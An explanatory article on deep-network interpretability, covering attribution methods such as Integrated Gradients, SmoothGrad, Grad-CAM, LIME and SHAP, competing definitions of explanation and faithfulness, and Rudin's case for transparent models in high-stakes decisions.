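# Interpretability of deep neural networks: what the 2019 literature meant by explanation and how it tested explanations

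## Deep networks and the explanation methods in use by 2019

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained deep neural network does and why it produces its outputs. The field grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, when deep networks came to dominate image classification and speech recognition, and around 2019 researchers published dozens of surveys and experiments. They disagreed about what counts as an explanation, whether to explain a finished network or build one that people can read directly, and how to check that an explanation is faithful, meaning accurate about the model, and not just plausible to people.

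Most of the experiments concern post hoc explanations, which come from a separate method run on a model after training. Designers of transparent models instead constrain the model in advance so that a person can follow how it reaches an output. Post hoc methods usually produce a feature attribution, a list of numbers for how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to one output. A saliency map shows these numbers as a heatmap over an image.

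### What a deep network computes

A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a collection of neurons in successive layers. Each neuron takes the numbers coming out of the layer before, typically forms a weighted sum of them, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole chain as one formula:

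$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Here $x$ is the input as a list of numbers (three per pixel for a colour image), the $W$ are tables of weights, the $b$ are constants called biases, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. $\phi$ is usually the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Their outputs, called feature maps, are grids that record how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each position. Training adjusts the weights and biases, example by example, until the outputs fit the labels.

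The last layer of a classifier gives one raw number, or logit, for each class $c$; call it $S_c$. A final step, the softmax, turns these into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

An explanation has to start from either the logit or the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit when they searched for images typical of a class, because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the score for "cat" has dropped. Below, "model score" means whichever of the two a method explains.

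The gradient of the model score is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input number. Each measures how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. Training already uses backpropagation, an efficient procedure that computes such derivatives by working backwards through the layers from the output. Running it once, back to the pixels, gives the gradient for an image.

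Anyone who has a deep network's file can print every weight, but that does not make the network easy to understand. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and that a deep network cannot serve as its own explanation because people do not find it easy to understand. Size is one reason. The image networks that Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained in *Striving for Simplicity* had from about one million to more than 50 million parameters. Even for a linear model, whose weights can all be inspected, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, doubt that anyone could understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute.

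Unlike a weight in a linear model, a weight in an early layer of a deep network has no fixed effect on the output, because its effect depends on which ReLUs in later layers are active for a given input. The weights also depend partly on chance during training. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that two different settings of the weights can compute exactly the same function, and training may end at either one.

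### Explaining one output or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one output for one input, such as why a particular photograph got a high score for "boat". A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across inputs. Simonyan and colleagues produced one of each. For the global explanation, they held the weights fixed, started from an all-zero image $I$ and changed its pixels step by step to maximise $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$, where $S_c(I)$ is the score for class $c$ and the second term keeps pixel values small. The result is a synthetic image showing what raises the class score. For the local explanation, they ranked the pixels of a real photograph by their influence on the score.

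Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. Montavon and colleagues note that a single synthetic picture may represent a class badly if the members of the class fall into several distinct groups. A feature that matters across the model as a whole may also be irrelevant near a particular input, or vice versa, so Ribeiro and colleagues ask for an explanation to hold at least in the neighbourhood of that input. The methods that follow are all local.

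### Gradients, and where they fail

The simplest of them is the gradient map. Simonyan and colleagues argue from the linear case: if the score were $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight would show how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient at $x_0$:

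$$w = \left. \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} \right|_{x_0}$$

At each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels. It measures sensitivity. In Montavon and colleagues' example of a network that scores images for cars, the gradient indicates what would make the picture more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car in the first place.

Gradient times input estimates each feature's contribution to the model's score by multiplying the feature's value by its derivative, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. In a linear model with no constant term, this product is exactly the feature's share of the score. The products also add up to the score in a ReLU network without biases, because scaling the input of such a network by any positive factor scales its output by the same factor. However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*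 that if black is coded as zero, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted in the map, however much the network depends on it. The multiplication can also carry a sharp edge from the photograph into the map when the gradient contains none.

Real networks do have biases, and a network with one input and one ReLU is enough to show the trouble. Sundararajan and colleagues use

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

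at the input $x = 2$, with 0 as the baseline input, a reference that stands for the absence of information (for an image network, often a black picture). Up to $x = 1$ this function simply equals $x$; beyond that it stays at 1. So the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and since there is only one feature, that feature accounts for the whole change. But the curve is flat at $x = 2$. The gradient there is 0, and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. Researchers call this saturation: a feature has a large effect over its full range and none in the immediate vicinity of the input.

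Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. Let $p_t = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$ be the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that line. Feature $i$ then receives

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \left. \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right|_{p_t} dt$$

In the example, $p_t$ is $2t$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the entire change in output. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ when summed over the features, a property called completeness. For a real network, a finite sum replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues estimated that this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural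 Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used 25 steps from a black image.

The gradient is correct here, since a small change to $x$ at 2 does not change the output. Integrated Gradients measures a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, so its result depends on the baseline chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both attributions explain the same prediction of the same model, and each is correct for its baseline.

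### Methods that aim at a clearer picture

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered specks. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the specks might be true, in that the network might depend on just those pixels, but they suspect another cause. Along a very short line between two images that look identical to a person, they found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

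$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the original map and each $g_j$ is a fresh draw of random noise. They recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Variants average the squares of the maps or take their variance. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients this way estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. How much this reveals about the original model depends on how closely the blurred version matches it.

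Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see which parts of an image activate a given neuron, and they built on an earlier technique, Deconvnet, with the same purpose. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the rules side by side. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward and $r$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back:

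| Method | Signal passed further back | $z = 3$, $r = -2$ | $z = -1$, $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $r$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | $\max(0, r)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | $\max(0, r)$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation blocks every signal that either of the other two rules would block. Its images are crisp, but they are no longer the gradient of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues state. Because the method blocks negative signals, it also cannot show evidence against a class, a drawback that Wang and colleagues stress.

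There was a further complaint. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same picture whichever animal they asked about. Grad-CAM gives up fine detail to fix this. It stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps $A^k$ still preserve position, and averages the gradient over each map to get one weight per map:

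$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of positions in a map. The outer ReLU keeps only the positions that count in favour of class $c$; without it, the maps sometimes spread over other objects. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which they stretch to the size of the photograph. They also multiply the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the output of Guided Backpropagation and call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

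### Local surrogates: LIME and SHAP

All the methods so far need access to the inside of the network. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs only its outputs. It fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complicated one, in the neighbourhood of a single input. For an image it first cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels. It then greys out random selections of patches, records the model score for each altered picture, and fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to pictures close to the original. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

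$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of the imitation, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity, in practice a cap on the number of patches or words. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a text classifier (not a deep network) that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanation for one post rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the features it is given, so a list of image patches present or absent cannot show that a model labels pictures as retro because they are sepia-toned.

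SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, also explains an output as a sum of effects of features that are present or absent, but it takes the size of each effect from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the expected model score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $d$ the number of features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \left( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right)$$

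The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the score when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, and practitioners approximate. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with different sample weights, which Lundberg and Lee derive so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

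Most of these tools are still in use. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey describe feature attribution as one of the main interfaces between complex models and their users, and the methods they list include Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. Much current research instead studies the internal parts of language models and is called mechanistic interpretability.

### Different questions and no answer key

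Two well-founded methods can contradict each other even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients, their own method, with Shapley values on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points $x_1$ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients credits it with the whole change in output. The Shapley calculation switches the features on one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. The output stays at 0 until the second feature is switched on, so each feature gets ½ on average. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

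A reader can see what each number means in a formula this short, but no one has a correct explanation of a deep network's prediction on a photograph to compare an attribution with. Wang and colleagues point out that each feature has an unknown attribution and only one prediction constrains them all, so infinitely many solutions fit. Hooker and colleagues note that anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Smilkov and colleagues therefore judged SmoothGrad by eye on a sample of 200 images, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. That standard assumes the network uses the object. Integrated Gradients marked the leaf as well as the insect in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly. The method might have been wrong, or the network might have been using the leaf as evidence, and the map would look the same in either case.

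## What the surveys mean by interpretability and explanation

Around 2019 researchers had no agreed definition of explanation, so a saliency map that marks the leaf beside a butterfly could count as an explanation, a clue towards one, or neither. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 publications and found no common understanding of "interpretability" or "explainability", although many of the publications claimed to have achieved them.

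Surveys like this one are good evidence of how researchers use words and what they leave out, but poor evidence of which methods work. They compare publications without running the methods, so a technique can appear in every survey and still give false explanations.

### Several ideas under one word

Lipton (2016) begins *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* by considering why people want interpretability. Developers usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with known labels on examples held back from training. People ask for an interpretation when this comparison misses something they care about, so that a model can test well and still perform poorly in use. Lipton finds five motives for this demand in the literature.

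Lipton's first motive is trust, a term he thinks is unclear. If trust means confidence that the model predicts well, accuracy already provides it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means being comfortable with handing over control, then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. A second motive is causality: researchers hope to find hypotheses to test in a model's associations, such as one between smoking and lung cancer. People also want to know whether a model will transfer to new conditions. Lipton's example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Presumably these patients survived more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might withdraw the care that had kept them alive. The remaining motives are informativeness, which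 means giving useful information to a human decision-maker, and fairness.

These motives call for different kinds of explanation. A list of similar past cases can inform a doctor without revealing anything about how the model works, but an auditor looking for racial discrimination needs to know what the model relies on.

Lipton divides the products into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc interpretation, which concerns what else it can tell people. He distinguishes three levels of transparency:

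- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. For a deep network, nobody can guarantee in advance that training will succeed on a new problem.

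Lipton points out that humans have none of these three forms of transparency. A doctor's stated reasons for a diagnosis may come from a different process than the diagnosis did, so people are interpretable only in the post hoc sense. For models, he lists four kinds of post hoc explanation: explanations in words, visualisations of what a network has learned, local explanations such as saliency maps and LIME, and explanations by example, which show the training cases whose representations in the network are most similar to the input's.

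Lipton's best-known argument is against the belief that linear models and decision trees are inherently interpretable and neural networks are not. People can follow only so many steps in a "reasonable time", and although opinions about that limit may differ by a few orders of magnitude, some models exceed any such limit. A linear model with 10,000 word weights is hard to hold in mind, but a person can evaluate a network with four inputs, three hidden neurons and one output by hand, because it has only 19 weights and biases. A balanced decision tree 20 levels deep has about a million leaves but reaches each prediction in 20 yes-or-no questions. Lipton therefore allows for two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction.

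Linear models can fail on decomposability too. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. To match the accuracy of deep networks, linear models also often need heavily engineered features with no plain meaning, while networks work on nearly raw data. Lipton accepts that linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency.

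The argument shows that a model's type does not determine whether a person can follow it, but the networks in actual use remain just as hard to follow. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image.

Later surveys adapted Lipton's three levels, so authors who cite the same page for the same term may mean different things by it. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, say he dealt well with the question of meaning, but they describe simulatability as understanding a model's mechanism at the top level within a unified theory. They also call a linear classifier "totally understandable", with no exception for size. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest the levels, so that every simulatable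 model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. In Lipton's scheme, by contrast, the 19-parameter network is simulatable even though nothing guarantees that its training ends at a unique solution.

*A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. It credits the definition to Tim Miller, a computer scientist who took it from a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019), Biran and Cotton apply the word only to a model's internal operations and hold that a system can justify its outputs without being interpretable. The *Categorisation*, however, uses the definition to introduce an article about post hoc explanations.

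### Accuracy in two steps

In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) tried to organize the field by asking where an interpretation can go wrong. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. On this definition, people interpret a model to learn about the things it models, such as genes or patients, and errors can enter at two points.

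The model may approximate the relationships in the data poorly. Murdoch and colleagues call the quality of this approximation predictive accuracy, and they ask for more than a good average. They say that errors should not be concentrated in one class, and that nobody should interpret a model that changes dramatically when retrained on slightly less of the data. The interpretation may also describe the model poorly. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation method objectively captures what the model has learned.

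Their third criterion is relevancy, which means that an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, but these interpretations should be consistent with one another.

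The pneumonia model shows that descriptive and predictive accuracy can both be high while a reader still draws a false conclusion about causes. An interpretation reporting that asthma lowers the predicted risk would have high descriptive accuracy, because the model did learn that. The model's predictive accuracy could also be high, because asthma patients in the records died less often. A doctor who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would still be wrong. Murdoch and colleagues accept this limit. They separate their subject from causal inference and say that interpretable machine learning generally describes non-causal relationships, which can suggest causes for experimenters to test.

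They also describe a trade-off between descriptive and predictive accuracy. Building a transparent model gives high descriptive accuracy but sometimes lowers predictive accuracy. A post hoc method leaves the predictions unchanged but may describe a complicated model badly. Which kind of accuracy matters more depends on the purpose. In a fairness audit, for example, descriptive accuracy can come first.

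### Simple descriptions and complete ones

Gilpin and colleagues use "interpretability" more narrowly, to mean the goal of describing a system's internals simply enough for a person to understand, in terms meaningful to that person. They treat accuracy separately, as "completeness". A description is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A printout of every parameter and operation is perfectly complete, but a human reader would learn almost nothing from it.

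They reserve "explainability" for systems that offer both, so every explainable model is interpretable but not the reverse. Because increasing one usually reduces the other, they want researchers to judge a method across the whole range from the simplest description to the fullest, not at a single point.

"Completeness" has other meanings in the same literature. In Integrated Gradients, it concerns only the sum of the attributions, whereas Gilpin and colleagues care about how the network will treat other inputs. Fan and colleagues call an interpretation method complete if it works for as many data instances and data types as possible.

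Gilpin and colleagues also separate two questions about deep networks. The first, "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", is about processing, and they compare an answer to the execution trace of a program. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP all address this question. The second, "What information does the network contain?", is about representation and is comparable to asking about a program's data structures. Network dissection addresses it by measuring how well single units in an image network detect labelled concepts such as objects, textures and colours. A further group of systems is designed to produce explanations, for instance by generating a sentence that begins with "because". Two methods that are both labelled "interpretability" may therefore answer different questions, in which case comparing them would be meaningless.

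### Explanations as answers to a person

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability as the details and reasons a model gives a particular audience to make its workings clear or easy to follow. Whether something is an explanation can therefore depend on the reader. They class logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, as transparent, but say it may need post hoc explanations when the audience is not expert.

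The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also records which goals researchers name for explainable AI. Several authors call trustworthiness the primary goal, but the survey lists only nine publications under it, compared with more than 100 under informativeness and one under privacy. The survey's definitions are slightly inconsistent. It describes interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, in contrast to active explaining, but a few lines later defines it as the ability to explain. An explanation must be an accurate proxy for the decision-maker according to the glossary, but the main definition does not include this condition.

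In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He thought researchers in explainable AI had largely ignored this work and relied on their own intuitions instead. He defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and found that people's everyday explanations share three features.

Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative, called the foil, unsaid. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the foil is that she left it closed. The answer fails if the foil is that she turned on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. Explanations are also selected, in that people pick one or two causes out of very many, and social, in that the explainer fits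 them to what the other person already believes.

Miller therefore regards showing someone a chain of causes as causal attribution, which is not necessarily explanation. Contrast can make explaining easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", one need only say that the animal has eight legs and not six, without mentioning eyes or wings. But the system must still find out or guess which foil the person has in mind. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, deny that every why-question has a hidden foil, because people sometimes just want to know how a fact came about.

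Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, applied this strand of philosophy to the existing methods and argued that most of them produce simplified approximations, which resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. Newtonian physics is such a model. It works well for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales, and people who know these limits can use it safely. A gradient map approximates a network over a region of size zero. LIME covers a larger region, but its result depends on what replaces the missing parts of the image. Grey pixels seem to have no effect if the replacement is grey, and colour seems to have no effect if the replacement is a blurred copy of the photograph.

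They therefore recommend work on contrastive methods, including one that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed under the name "counterfactual explanations". It searches for an altered input $\tilde{x}$ that is close to the original $x$ but gets a different, specified score $T$:

$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(\tilde{x}) - T)^2 + d(\tilde{x}, x)$$

Here $f$ is the model score and $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty for any gap between $f(\tilde{x})$ and $T$ grows without bound, so the search has to reach the target score and then keep the change small. The person learns that the outcome would have been different with these other data. That statement is exactly true of the model, and people can use it without knowing the limits of an approximation. But it describes only one alternative, which may not interest the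 person who asked.

### One heatmap, six accounts

Suppose a network examines a slide of prostate tissue and predicts Gleason grade 4, a high grade on the scale pathologists use for prostate cancer. The pathologist also sees a Grad-CAM heatmap that is bright over one group of glands. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a heatmap of this kind as an example of explainability. The earlier accounts would classify it as follows.

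| Account | Is the heatmap an explanation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Yes, post hoc | It concerns one output and meets none of the three levels of transparency |
| Murdoch and colleagues | If it passes two checks | It must capture what the network learned and give this doctor insight |
| Gilpin and colleagues | In part | It is easy to read but gives little help in predicting the output for other slides |
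| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Depends on the reader | It must make the network's functioning clear to this pathologist |
| Miller | Not by itself | It points to causes without saying why the grade is 4 rather than 3 |
| Mittelstadt and colleagues | Not in the everyday sense | It is an approximation, useful to someone who knows where it fails |

These accounts lead to different ways of improving or checking the explanation. Someone persuaded by Miller would compute a map for the difference between the grade 4 and grade 3 scores, while someone persuaded by Mittelstadt and colleagues would show a similar slide that the network would have graded lower. Someone who follows Gilpin and colleagues would check whether the pathologist can now predict the network's output on new slides, and someone who follows Murdoch and colleagues would check whether the bright region matches what the network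 uses.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the network has learned to rely on a mark at the edge of the slide, left by the laboratory that handles the most serious cases. A map that highlights the edge would be faithful to the network but implausible, and the pathologist would probably dismiss it as nonsense. She would agree with a map that highlights abnormal glands, which would be plausible but unfaithful. The plausible map does more harm, since it hides a fault and gives her a reason to rely on the prediction.

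The standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Most of the surveys made a similar distinction under other names.

| Work | Accurate about the model | Convincing or acceptable to people |
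|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Faithful, correct | Plausible |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Descriptive accuracy | No term (relevancy means usefulness) |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Completeness; faithfulness for surrogate models | Persuasive, reasonable |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Accurate proxy | No term (comprehensible means understood) |
| Miller | Explanation of the actual decision process | Persuasion; justification, which argues that a decision is good |
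| Fan and colleagues | Consistency with the model's predictions | No term |
| Innani and colleagues | Faithfulness; causal validity | Clinical plausibility; causability |

The entries in a column are related but not exact synonyms. A heatmap can be faithful for one slide and still be incomplete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, because it does not help anyone predict the model's output on the next slide. Innani and colleagues test causal validity by covering the highlighted region and checking whether the prediction gets worse. They assess causability by asking whether the explanation helps an expert reach a clinically meaningful understanding, not just whether the expert finds it convincing.

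Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, compared fifteen surveys and grouped fidelity, descriptive accuracy and faithfulness into a single criterion, the accuracy of the explanation with respect to the model. Seven of the fifteen mention this criterion, and more mention users' trust. None gives a threshold for when an explanation is accurate enough. Löfström and colleagues treat the criteria that most surveys mention as commonly accepted. This is a reasonable way to measure common practice, but it cannot show that a criterion identifies true explanations.

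The surveys also disagree about whether plausibility is ever worth a loss of faithfulness. Miller suggests that when the aim is to create trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could be better if it leads the person to act in some positive way. Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to raise trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

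Miller's suggestion works only if the decision is right. An explanation chosen for its persuasiveness is just as persuasive when the decision is wrong, and people often ask for an explanation to find out whether the decision is right.

### The vocabulary in 2025 and 2026

The difference between interpretability and explainability remains unsettled in recent reviews. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that authors often use interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms for explainability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others treat the difference as secondary. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model, including its inner workings. Most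 participants thought the field needed common definitions.

One convention that has gained some ground is to use "interpretable" for transparent models and "explainable" for post hoc methods applied to opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of transparent models, had made this distinction by 2019. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adopts the terms this way, but only as working definitions. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, also follow the convention in *Position*, but they could not rely on it when they searched the literature. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use "interpretability" for work on networks that nobody designed to be readable.

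Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88 per cent of a sample of 25.

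There is more agreement on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) organises its account of evaluation around this distinction and also calls plausibility "persuasiveness". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws the same distinction. Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. As *Varied Explanations* notes, they cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight such measures and traces part of their disagreement to the concept of faithfulness itself, which does not specify exactly what relation between explanation and model a researcher should test.

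## Explaining a finished model or building a transparent one

An explanation of a network's reasoning is hard to check because nobody can observe that reasoning directly. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should avoid this problem in decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit by using transparent models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones after training.

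She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A transparent model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the subject. She gives no general definition because she thinks the right restriction differs from field to field.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

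Rudin begins by claiming that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere, and users do not know where.

The argument works for surrogate models, which she mainly has in mind. A surrogate gives an output for every input, so if it is not equivalent to the black box, it is wrong for some inputs. Many explanations are much narrower. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "boat", and 0.4 after someone greys out the water. A report of those two numbers is accurate even though it omits nearly everything about the network.

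Counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have altered the outcome, are also true, but Rudin gives a good reason to call them inadequate, because they may not name the change that is easiest to make. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt and 50 per cent more savings, when a job paying $500 more a week would also have been enough and might have been easier to get. The bank would struggle to know which change would be easiest for her.

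An appendix to her own article describes explanations that are short and still exact. For example, a model might deny a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of overdue accounts. An applicant who meets that condition can be given it as a complete reason, because the model would deny the loan whatever else the applicant's record contained. The reason is short even though the whole model might fill several pages. Such reasons are easy to read off a list of conditions and much harder to extract from a deep network, but that difficulty is practical, and it is logically possible for a partial explanation to be true.

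Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness may be unrealistic and call for a graded one. Under a graded standard, an imperfect explanation can still be useful if people know how closely it follows the model and for which inputs.

Rudin argues that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, one can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because anyone who can run both models can compare their outputs in each case and discard the surrogate's explanation when they differ. The other 90 per cent of cases are more troubling, because the outputs agree and comparing them does not show whether the two models reached them for the same reasons.

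### The same outputs from different features

A surrogate can match a model's outputs while using features that the model ignores. Suppose a black box predicts arrest based only on whether a person has two or more prior offences. In the available data, everyone in group A has zero or one prior offence and everyone in group B has two or three. An analyst fits a linear surrogate to the predictions, using the number of offences and the group as features. The best fit puts all the weight on the group and none on the offences, so the surrogate reproduces every prediction but wrongly attributes them to group membership. To discover the error, the analyst would have to query the black box about a case absent from the data, such as a member of group B with no prior offences.

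Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind in 2016 when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. By her account, ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the race term may only reflect the linear model's poor fit. Rudin says only that it is "entirely possible" that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot check this while the formula is secret.

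Her criticism also does not apply to ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which does not depend on any theory about which features COMPAS uses. ProPublica reported that COMPAS gave high-risk ratings more often to Black defendants who did not reoffend than to white defendants who did not.

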